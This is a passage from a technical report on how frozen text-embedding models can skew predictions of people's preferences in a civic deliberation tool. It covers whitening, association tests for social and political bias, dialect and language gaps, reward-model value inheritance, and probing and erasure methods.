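Researchers remove these components because they often reflect how common a word is. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) calls word frequencies "arguably unrelated" to meaning. That is a judgment about what matters, and it may not hold for preferences. In a debate about one proposal, a direction with wide spread could separate supporters from opponents, as the main direction did in the votes on Uber in Taiwan. Removing it would make a distinction that was learnable from few votes impossible to recover from any number of them.

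Whitening keeps all the directions but gives the vectors equal spread along each one. After centring, it divides each vector's position along every principal component by that component's standard deviation. This raises the timetable's standard deviation from 0.1 to 1, so the software can recover 91% of the timetable's weight from 100 ratings instead of 10,000.

Whitening also widens every other narrow component. Suppose 20 of the 768 components contain differences that residents care about, and the other 748 contain incidental differences in wording. After whitening, the wording differences account for 97% of the average squared length of a vector, so they largely determine cosine similarity. A weighted sum can also fit them as easily as it can fit the timetable. If the timetable and an incidental difference in wording share a component, whitening magnifies both equally and doesn't separate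 them.

Whitening is also difficult with small collections. After centring, 500 comments can vary along at most 499 directions, so at least 269 of the 768 have a standard deviation of zero, and whitening them would mean dividing by zero. Developers have to drop these directions or add a small constant to the variances, and the cut-off or constant they pick determines how much the narrowest remaining directions count.

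Ridge regression on the original vectors assumes that the timetable affects ratings a tenth as much as stance does. On whitened vectors, it assumes that the timetable and any spelling quirk with its own component affect ratings as much as stance does.

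## Social and political leanings carried by the model

Whitening and the other repairs in the previous section change how much each direction counts, but not what the encoder learned from its training text, which covers some groups, views and languages far more than others.

There are two ways this can produce the skewed preference predictions described in the first section. The encoder may associate someone's wording with a group or view, which shifts that person's scores towards whatever else it associates with that group or view. It may also represent some people's texts less precisely, which makes the distinctions they care about harder to learn.

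### How each effect becomes a wrong prediction

Suppose the city asks residents which of two arguments for a higher minimum wage they prefer:

- A: "It rewards ambition and hard work."
- B: "It helps families look after each other."

A resident named Rosa began her comment with "As a mother of two". She slightly prefers A, by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the true chance that she picks A is 62%. But the encoder associates mothers with family and care, which adds 1 to B's score. As a result, the software estimates the chance at 38%.

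Rosa's later choices between arguments of these two kinds can correct the error. Suppose each choice gives the software a noisy reading of how far off it was, and the software fits a personal correction by ridge regression with penalty λ. After n choices, the share of the tilt that remains is on average λ / (n + λ). With λ = 10:

| Rosa's choices | Tilt remaining | Predicted chance that she prefers A |
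|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 60% |

The tilt matters most for people who have given little data. It never shrinks in a tool that relies on cosine similarity and collects no votes. Other residents' votes help reduce it only if the encoder tilts their scores the same way.

Lower resolution causes a different error. Suppose two residents each prefer a fast raise to a slow one by 2 points, so the true chance is 88%. One rates comments in standard English, where the direction that separates the timetables has a standard deviation of 1. The other rates comments in a dialect that was rare in the encoder's training text, where the standard deviation is 0.3. The ridge formula from the previous section, again with λ = 10, gives these predictions:

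| Ratings | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 54% |
| 100 | 86% | 72% |

The software does not push the second resident towards any particular view. Its predictions for that resident stay close to 50%, so incidental differences in wording can easily determine which comment it ranks higher.

### Association tests and their limits

The usual way to look for a tilt is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. The association of a word w is

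s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A permutation test then checks how often a random division of the target words would produce a difference as large.

Suppose two male names have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with career, and two female names have 0.02 and −0.02. The averages differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.045, so the effect size d, which is the first number divided by the second, is 1.8. The maximum for sets of equal size is 2. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8. A large effect size therefore means the encoder separates the two sets consistently, but a developer can't use it to work out how far the association would move anyone's score.

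The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the same idea to sentences by putting the words into bland templates such as "This is a nurse" (*MABEL*, 2022). *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which introduced the test, found many significant associations but also odd sensitivities, and warned that the results might not hold beyond the words and sentences it used. Effect sizes from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) divides by the spread of the attribute sentences, while WEAT divides by the spread of the targets.

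Uneven spread affects these tests too, because they use cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the score on the test of whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons rose from −0.87, the opposite of what people think, to 1.05. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests on European-American and African-American names.

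The whitened results aren't obviously the right ones. Ono and colleagues point out that whitening brought GPT-2's word similarities much closer to human judgments. But for the two contrastively trained models, which most resemble today's encoders, whitening slightly worsened agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity. A developer who wants to know whether an encoder associates Black names with unpleasant words may get either answer, depending on how the vectors are processed.

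### Why removing a direction may not remove the association

When an association test finds gender bias in word embeddings, an obvious repair is to identify the direction that separates "he" from "she" and delete it from every vector. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings contain such a direction, along which "man" relates to "computer programmer" as "woman" relates to "homemaker".

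Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods and concluded that they mostly hide the bias. Gender could still be recovered from the distances between words that the methods had supposedly made neutral. A toy example with two coordinates shows how this can happen:

| | Gender direction | Other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −1 | −2 |
| receptionist | −1 | −2 |
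| captain | 1 | 2 |
| engineer | 1 | 2 |

Deleting the first column leaves no difference along the gender direction, so a test of that direction alone would find nothing. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". If the votes used to train the software favour one cluster, the software can shift the weight to the second column and make much the same predictions as before.

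Deleting the gender direction, like removing the widest directions, can erase a distinction between preferences. A comment on maternity leave probably lies partly along the gender direction, so deleting the direction may make the comment harder to tell apart from one on sick leave.

### Associations in recent encoders

Most of this work used word vectors and language models from before 2022, but newer encoders have similar associations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran WEAT on two recent encoders with 40 job advertisements. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The effect sizes measure how much more closely the agentic advertisements were associated with male terms than the communal ones were:

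| Encoder | Job titles | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-embedding | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-embedding | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote the advertisements with the help of a language model, and the agentic and communal versions differed in occupation as well as wording. "Regional Director" was an agentic title and "Patient Care Coordinator" a communal one, so part of the association may be with occupation rather than style.

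They also asked six chat models to rate how well each job suited a candidate. Women scored 6.72 out of 10 for agentic advertisements and 7.53 for communal ones, while the difference for men was small and not significant. When the chat models were given only the job titles, the difference for women disappeared, even though the titles had produced large effect sizes in the encoders. These results are compatible because the chat models and encoders are different systems, but they illustrate that a high WEAT score is poor evidence about the size of any later error.

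*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) found significant associations between gender and occupation in an encoder for matching people with jobs and in the model its developers started from. Similar associations in a preference system could cause the error in Rosa's case, but neither paper compared the encoders' scores with what real applicants wanted.

### Do encoders return articles that share the searcher's politics?

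Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how political wording affects search results. They used about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, which groups articles by story and labels their political lean, and kept only groups with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same story from the same angle.

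One pair concerned an official report on raising the US minimum wage to $10.10. The left-leaning query asked whether this was a fair way to reduce inequality and lift people out of poverty. The right-leaning one asked whether it would spread job losses unfairly. For each query, Tang and colleagues took the top ten articles and computed

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

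They then subtracted the left query's lean from the right query's. A positive gap means that searchers get more articles from their own side.

A more natural test used questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. Two language models classified each writer's politics, which left 1,327 questions from liberals and 1,225 from conservatives. The gap here includes only articles that two other language models both judged relevant.

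| Retriever | Paired queries | Paired queries, adjusted for vocabulary | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25, keyword search | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

Every gap is positive and statistically significant, but the paired gaps are small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a gap of 0.023 amounts to one replacement in about nine pairs of queries. For OpenAI's encoder, the gap amounts to one replacement in every four to five pairs. The Reddit gaps are larger partly because the calculation leaves out irrelevant articles, which have no consistent lean. The Reddit questions also differ in topic, so some of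 the gap may reflect what liberals and conservatives ask about.

Tang and colleagues argue that the gaps reflect more than vocabulary. They scored each query by how typical its words were of one side, and most of the paired gaps remained after they adjusted for this score. However, the BM25 result makes it hard to rule out vocabulary as the explanation. BM25 only matches words, so a complete adjustment for vocabulary should have brought its gap close to zero, but the gap fell only from 0.043 to 0.038. The adjustment evidently fails to remove much of the effect of word matching, and the same could be true for the encoders.

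Whether the paired gap is an error is also debatable. The two queries about the $10.10 wage make different claims, and an article about job losses is a better answer to the one about job losses. Tang and colleagues worry mainly about echo chambers, which is a reasonable concern for a search engine. A system that predicts preferences has a different goal, and the lean of most people's wording is probably useful evidence of what they will endorse. The tilt hurts people like Rosa, whose wording resembles that of a group they disagree with, and a single query gives the software no other evidence of their views.

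### When the encoder understands some people less well

The same study contains one of the clearer measurements of lower resolution. Tang and colleagues took 112,165 answers from doctors on an online health service and checked how high each retriever ranked the answer that a patient had received. They took 4,999 questions in what they call White Mainstream English and used existing software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language.

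The score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. Rewriting a question lowered the score by 0.023 to 0.051 for the five encoders and by 0.024 for keyword search. The gap in score between 659 real questions in White Mainstream English and 647 with African American features was larger for most encoders, from 0.034 to 0.091, though it was not statistically significant for BGE-large.

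Neither comparison isolates dialect perfectly. The rewriting software turned "how can the renal function be monitored" into "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which few people would write, so this test probably exaggerates the effect. The real questions came from different patients with different problems. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in one group, and those topics might be harder to match. Still, both tests found a gap in the same direction, and translating the real questions into White Mainstream English did not close it.

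Embeddings may also represent some political views at lower resolution. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), language-model agents rated Swiss parties' press releases on behalf of individual lawmakers, once from a structured record of the lawmaker's positions and once from the lawmaker's speeches. The two sets of ratings agreed less for the more conservative parties. One proposed explanation is that conservative positions are more varied. Another is that support and opposition are easier to identify in left-leaning texts, which more often state what should be done, than in right-leaning texts, which more often describe how things are. This experiment did not use embeddings, but an encoder could have the same difficulty representing the view of a resident who writes "small shops are closing" without stating a conclusion.

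### Can developers cancel a political lean?

An encoder can also lean the same way for everyone, however they word their questions. Kim, Springer and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an encoder finds a document and a language model uses it to answer a question. They asked neutral questions, such as how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses, and measured political lean from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative). They ran a similar test with questions whose answer could be a famous man or a famous woman, where −1 means always male.

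With the encoder GTE-base, the top document had an average lean of −0.43 on politics and −0.25 on gender. These figures include any lean in the collection of documents, because an encoder can only return what is there. Kim and colleagues model the whole system as

system lean = s × encoder lean + language model's own lean + ε

where s is the language model's sensitivity to the retrieved document and ε covers everything else.

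They fine-tuned GTE-base in 120 ways, half for each task, by rewarding it for returning documents about women or with conservative views. For each task they chose 20 of the resulting encoders, spread across the range of leans, and connected them to six language models. The system's lean rose in a straight line with the encoder's. The encoder lean that made the whole system neutral on politics was very different for different language models:

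| Language model | Its own lean | System lean with original encoder | Encoder lean needed for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

A neutral encoder would therefore have left some of these systems with a clear political lean. Kim and colleagues recommend giving the encoder the opposite bias, and light fine-tuning achieved this with little loss in search quality. On a standard retrieval benchmark, the original encoder scored 0.526, and the encoders that neutralised the political lean scored between 0.481 and 0.526.

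Despite the straight lines, the formula needs a large ε for Llama 405B. The model's own lean is −0.81, but the system is neutral when the encoder's lean is only 0.04. The numbers in the table imply a sensitivity of about 1, so ε has to be about 0.77. Giving this model any document apparently removes most of its lean, so its lean without documents is a poor guide to how much correction the encoder needs.

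Defining neutral as zero lean, where liberal and conservative answers are equally common, is also a choice. If two thirds of a city's residents want a higher minimum wage, adjusting the encoder until predicted support is 50% would misrepresent them. To correct a tilt in predicted preferences, developers need to compare each group's predicted preferences with its votes.

The training text is one possible source of such leans. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open language models. They classified over 90% of documents as neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation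 does not show that the data caused the models' stances. The study covers models that generate text rather than encoders, but developers often build encoders from such models.

### Evidence across languages

In a city where people write in several languages, an encoder can favour a comment because of its language. Suppose a Spanish-speaking resident agrees with an English comment and disagrees with a Spanish one, and their similarity scores before any effect of language are 0.70 and 0.62. If sharing a language adds 0.10, the Spanish comment scores 0.72 and ranks above the one the resident agrees with.

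Search tests suggest that models favour documents in particular languages, though to very different degrees. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that multilingual-E5, a strong cross-lingual search encoder, favoured documents in the query's own language almost as much as keyword search did. Another encoder, Nomic, returned documents more evenly across languages, and contrastive training greatly reduced the bias of an older model, XLM-R. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that models used to re-rank search results favoured both the query's language and English. For one of these models, about 60% of the selected documents were in those two languages.

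Embeddings also represent some languages in more detail than others. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that the embedding of a mixed-language document usually reflected the first segment best, but represented English segments well wherever they appeared. If a resident writes a paragraph in Korean followed by one in English, the embedding may give the English paragraph disproportionate weight.

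A higher embedding similarity doesn't always affect a system's final output. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested whether language models are more likely to cite a document in the query's language because its embedding is closer to the query's. The size of the similarity advantage did not reliably predict which document the models cited. A deliberation tool that ranks comments directly by cosine similarity has no later stage that could weaken the effect.

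There is much less evidence about culture than about language. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended WEAT to other languages, but based its tests on the original English ones and their selection of biases. The search experiments measure which language a document is in, but don't test whether an encoder can distinguish two political positions that matter in one country and have no close equivalent in English.

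### Values that reward models inherit

The most direct evidence that a starting model affects learned preferences comes from reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They had each one score a fixed list of words as answers to 54 variations of two questions. Half of the variations asked for the greatest or best thing ever in one word, and half asked for the worst.

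The list came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing ever.

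The differences were of medium size, with Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers included 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, while the Gemma-based models' top ten included no agency words and 5 communion words.

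A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing instead of the best. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher for both questions, so these differences seem to reflect a preference for certain words more than a moral view.

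Christian and colleagues traced the difference between agency and communion to the underlying language models. Llama and Gemma already assigned different probabilities to these words before instruction tuning. In comparisons of Llama and Gemma chat models by how much each favoured possible answers to the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" ranked above "Love" for Llama in all 21 pairings.

To test whether preference data could remove the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models, researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 human preferences and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another. With the 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of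 data mattered, and it took about 100,000 preferences or more to largely overcome the gap.

Training on more preferences did not always remove the differences between models. A model based on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma model, and after 106,000 preferences it still differed clearly from the Llama one. The gap between another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models was still large after more than 630,000 preferences. That team had used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

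The models received the same preferences but ranked the answers differently, so the preferences cannot have determined the rankings alone. The data probably contained few questions like these, so the starting model supplied what the preferences did not, as the encoder's associations did for Rosa before she had voted. The experiment does not establish whether "love" or "freedom" is the better answer, or which model is closer to what people think.

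All of these reward models were fine-tuned, so the result applies to frozen encoders only by analogy. An inherited leaning might be harder to remove when only the scorer can change, or easier if it lies along one wide direction that a few votes can correct. The city therefore cannot work out from the figure of 100,000 preferences how many votes it would need.

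## What probes show about values stored in embeddings

When cosine similarity gives Dana and her opponent a high score, a developer can't tell from the score whether her vector lacks her stance or contains it but is influenced more by wording. A new scorer can fix the problem only if the vector contains her stance. Researchers use probes to check whether it does.

### How a linear probe works

To test whether an encoder's vectors contain stance on the minimum wage, a researcher would:

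1. Collect comments and label each one as for or against a raise.
2. Embed the comments with the frozen encoder.
3. Set some of the comments aside.
4. Fit weights w and a constant b to the rest, so that the formula below matches their labels as closely as possible.
5. Measure how well the formula predicts the labels of the comments set aside.

P(supports a raise) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

In the toy encoder from the first section, a probe with weights of (0, 0, 0, 3) and b = 0 gives Dana a 95% chance of supporting a raise and her opponent a 5% chance. Unlike cosine similarity, the probe can give wording a weight of zero, so it separates Dana from her opponent.

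Testing on new comments is essential, because a linear probe with enough coordinates can fit any labels.

Probes can find stance in current encoders after training on very few passages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write passages for and against positions on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained probes on ten passages for and ten against, using three recent encoders. The average passage in favour scored above the average passage against in 94.9% of the combinations. Single passages were harder to tell apart. When they left one passage out of training and scored it, the area under the curve averaged 0.792.

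The passages came from language models instructed to argue for one side, so they were probably easier to classify than a resident's two-line comment. The probes were worse at measuring degrees of support. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.37 with human ratings on a five-level scale, while the correlation between human raters was 0.64.

### Did the probe find the property or memorise it?

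A flexible probe can get a high score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity":

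| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large network does almost as well on the random ones, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

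Selectivity remains a common check, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. Other papers question control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) but random tags do not, so the best approach to the control task is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, which makes it harder to use as a measure of the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the vectors, which also penalises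 complicated probes.

Control tasks need some adaptation for preferences. If a researcher gave each comment a random label, every probe would score about 50% on new comments, because labels memorised in training would not help to predict theirs. But deliberation data often include the same statements in training and testing, with votes from different people. A scorer can then learn that a particular statement is popular without learning why people like it.

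### Information that only some scorers can use

A probe's result also depends on what kind of function it can fit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but none that someone without the key can use. The paper defines the information that a family of predictors V can use as

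usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can achieve without the vector X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If loss is measured in bits, the lowest average loss for predicting a fair coin toss is one bit.

The amount of information a predictor can use from an embedding can depend heavily on the family of predictors it comes from. Take the resident who approves of a raise if it is either large or fast, but not both. Suppose the four kinds of proposal are equally common and two coordinates record size and speed. A linear predictor can do no better than predict a 50% chance of approval every time, so it can use 0 bits, while a small neural network can predict every answer and so use the full bit.

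A linear predictor can also use the full bit if it is given a third coordinate for raises that are both large and fast, even though the first two coordinates fully determine the third. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that transforming a representation can make information more usable without adding any.

This defines two of the failures in the first section more precisely. No predictor can use a lost distinction, but a linear predictor can use one that is outweighed. Cosine similarity cannot use an outweighed distinction because it has no weights to adjust.

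In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions about values in many languages, translated everything into English and tried to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced each answer. With frozen vectors from the encoder Nomic, comparing an answer to its nearest neighbours was right 1.0% of the time, barely above the 0.8% expected by chance. A linear probe on the same vectors was right 7.1% of the time, so it used information in the vectors that distances between neighbours mostly did not reflect. Because the labels identify a model and a language, that information may have been traces of style or translation instead of values.

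### Removing a property to see what changes

A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from the vectors. It does not show that a particular scorer uses the property. In the toy encoder, a probe can recover stance perfectly, but deleting the stance column does not change how cosine ranks the two comments for Dana:

| | Cosine with stance | Cosine without stance |
|---|---|---|
| "ought to pay at least fifteen dollars" | 0.56 | 0.50 |
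| "should not rise to $15" | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this kind of deletion into a test. They applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
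4. Measure how much worse the model predicts words.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
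| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing this information from the embeddings did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on a property. In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. A property can therefore matter for one task and not for another, even in the same model.

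Later methods remove less from the embeddings. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes the average vector the same for every group while changing the vectors as little as possible. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can predict the group better than a constant guess. For a property with two values, the formula removes at most one direction.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied this formula to frozen text embeddings. In one multilingual search test, the correct document came first only 18% of the time, but this rose to 83% after they erased each document's language from the vectors. Erasure cannot add information about a document's content, so the vectors must already have contained that information, outweighed by language. When they clustered US congressional bills together with newspaper articles, erasing the source made the clusters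 match policy topics better for all ten encoders. Erasure did not lower scores on a standard retrieval benchmark.

Erasure is harder to interpret when the erased property is correlated with something else that matters. Suppose residents write about either rent (+1) or closing shops (−1), and either support a raise (+1) or oppose it (−1). If 80% of those who write about rent support a raise and 80% of those who write about shops oppose it, erasing the theme with LEACE leaves a single number, stance − 0.6 × theme:

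| | Rent | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a raise | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Opposes a raise | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average is now 0 for both themes, so a linear probe for theme fails. But the average gap between supporters and opponents has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, because removing the theme also removed part of the stance signal. Among residents who agree about the raise, you can still tell from the number which theme they wrote about.

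He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two binary properties are associated, erasing one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased property detectable among items that share the other. For example, after they erased whether a patient had a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. So if a city erases theme and the scorer's predictions get worse, the scorer may have relied on theme, or the erasure may have damaged the signal for stance.

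### Does the widest direction measure well-being?

The idea of recovering human judgments from word statistics predates modern encoders. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues studied how the meanings of survey questions shape the statistics of people's answers. Researchers at the time often used latent semantic analysis, which derives vectors from how often words occur together, to compare questions. In 2021, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral dimension" in BERT.

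In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), Freire, Tan and colleagues looked for a similar direction for well-being. They used pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, someone eats either an apple that turns out to be sour or a laundry detergent pod. They embedded the scenarios, found the direction along which the embeddings varied most and predicted that the scenario further along it was the more pleasant one. They used the human labels only to decide which end of the direction was pleasant and where to set the cut-off.

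With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set. The best result with 300 directions was 81.84%.

The 73.9% was unusually high. Averaged over prompts and model sizes, a single direction scored 53% to 63%, depending on the model family and on whether the method processed the scenarios separately or as pairs. With 300 directions, the averages were 73% to 80%. So most of these models contain a good deal of information about pleasantness, but it seldom lies mainly along the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

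The choice of scenarios also helped, because they were written to differ in pleasantness, which makes pleasantness more likely to be a major source of variation. In a collection of comments about the minimum wage, the direction of greatest variation might instead separate comments about rent from comments about shops. The crowdworkers judged from the point of view of a typical person in the US, and the dataset's creators dropped scenarios that caused substantial disagreement. The result therefore applies to judgments that most people share, whereas a deliberation platform has to predict where people disagree.

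### Recovering the structure of human values

A second positive result concerns which values tend to go together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values, such as achievement and power, next to each other and conflicting ones, such as conformity and self-direction, on opposite sides. His questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, for example someone who thinks it is important "to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar they are to that person.

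Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, asked whether an encoder could reproduce the circle from the text of the items alone. Unprocessed embeddings could not, because they gave almost no negative correlations, and the theory depends on opposed values being negatively correlated. Pellert and colleagues blame the features that all the items share, such as their phrasing. These add the same large component to every vector, as in a toy example with two opposed items:

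| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.80 |
| After subtracting the average | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Their method, SQuID, centres the 57 item vectors by subtracting their average, and needs no retraining or human ratings.

This step can produce negative correlations even from random vectors. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal length, the average cosine between different items is −1/56. Negative correlations are therefore informative only if the right values are opposed. Pellert and colleagues compared the similarities between all 171 pairs of values with survey data from 49 countries. For the encoder Linq-Embed-Mistral, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.74, so the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the human data.

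They also reduced both sets of similarities to two-dimensional maps and rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. The maps' agreement was 0.88 on the first axis and 0.82 on the second. By the convention Pellert and colleagues cite, 0.85 to 0.94 is "fair", so the second axis falls slightly short. Other encoders did worse, including one that other researchers had fine-tuned on personality questionnaires, which scored 0.53 and 0.26.

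The questionnaire is public, and Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that it could have been in the encoders' training data. But there is some evidence that the structure is not specific to this questionnaire or to encoders. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted ten value directions from the internal activity of language models. The directions formed clusters consistent with Schwartz's theory, and two principal components explained 72.5% of their variance.

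An encoder can separate conformity from self-direction by topic because they are different subjects, but it has to handle negation to tell Dana from her opponent. Personality questionnaires often include reversed items, such as "I am rather careless" in a test of conscientiousness, and Pellert and colleagues say it is unclear how to reverse an embedding to match. The human correlations also describe populations, so they imply that people who value conformity tend to put less weight on self-direction, but they don't show how much a particular resident values either.

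### A projection learned from votes

Blair and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about preferences. They kept sentence-T5-XL frozen and fitted a linear map L to participants' votes, separately for each of their 11 datasets. The map compresses each embedding to 20 numbers, and the score is an ideal-point utility in the compressed space:

U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

Here a is the embedding of the participant's own comment, x is the embedding of a statement, and the same map applies to both. Blair and colleagues chose L to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, then tested it on participants whose votes they had not used.

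In the toy encoder, a good L would keep the stance column and discard the rest. The projection had a similar effect on the comment that begins "It should be legal". The comment's similarity to its reversed version fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and its similarity to its paraphrase rose from 0.82 to 0.99.

The map also did well on the hard triplets, although it had trained on none of them. The table compares it with cosine and with three variants, each of which drops one feature of the scorer:

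| Scorer on the same frozen embeddings | Natural data (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Linear map, shared, with distance | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Neural network instead of a linear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Inner product instead of distance | 77.9 | 73.3 |

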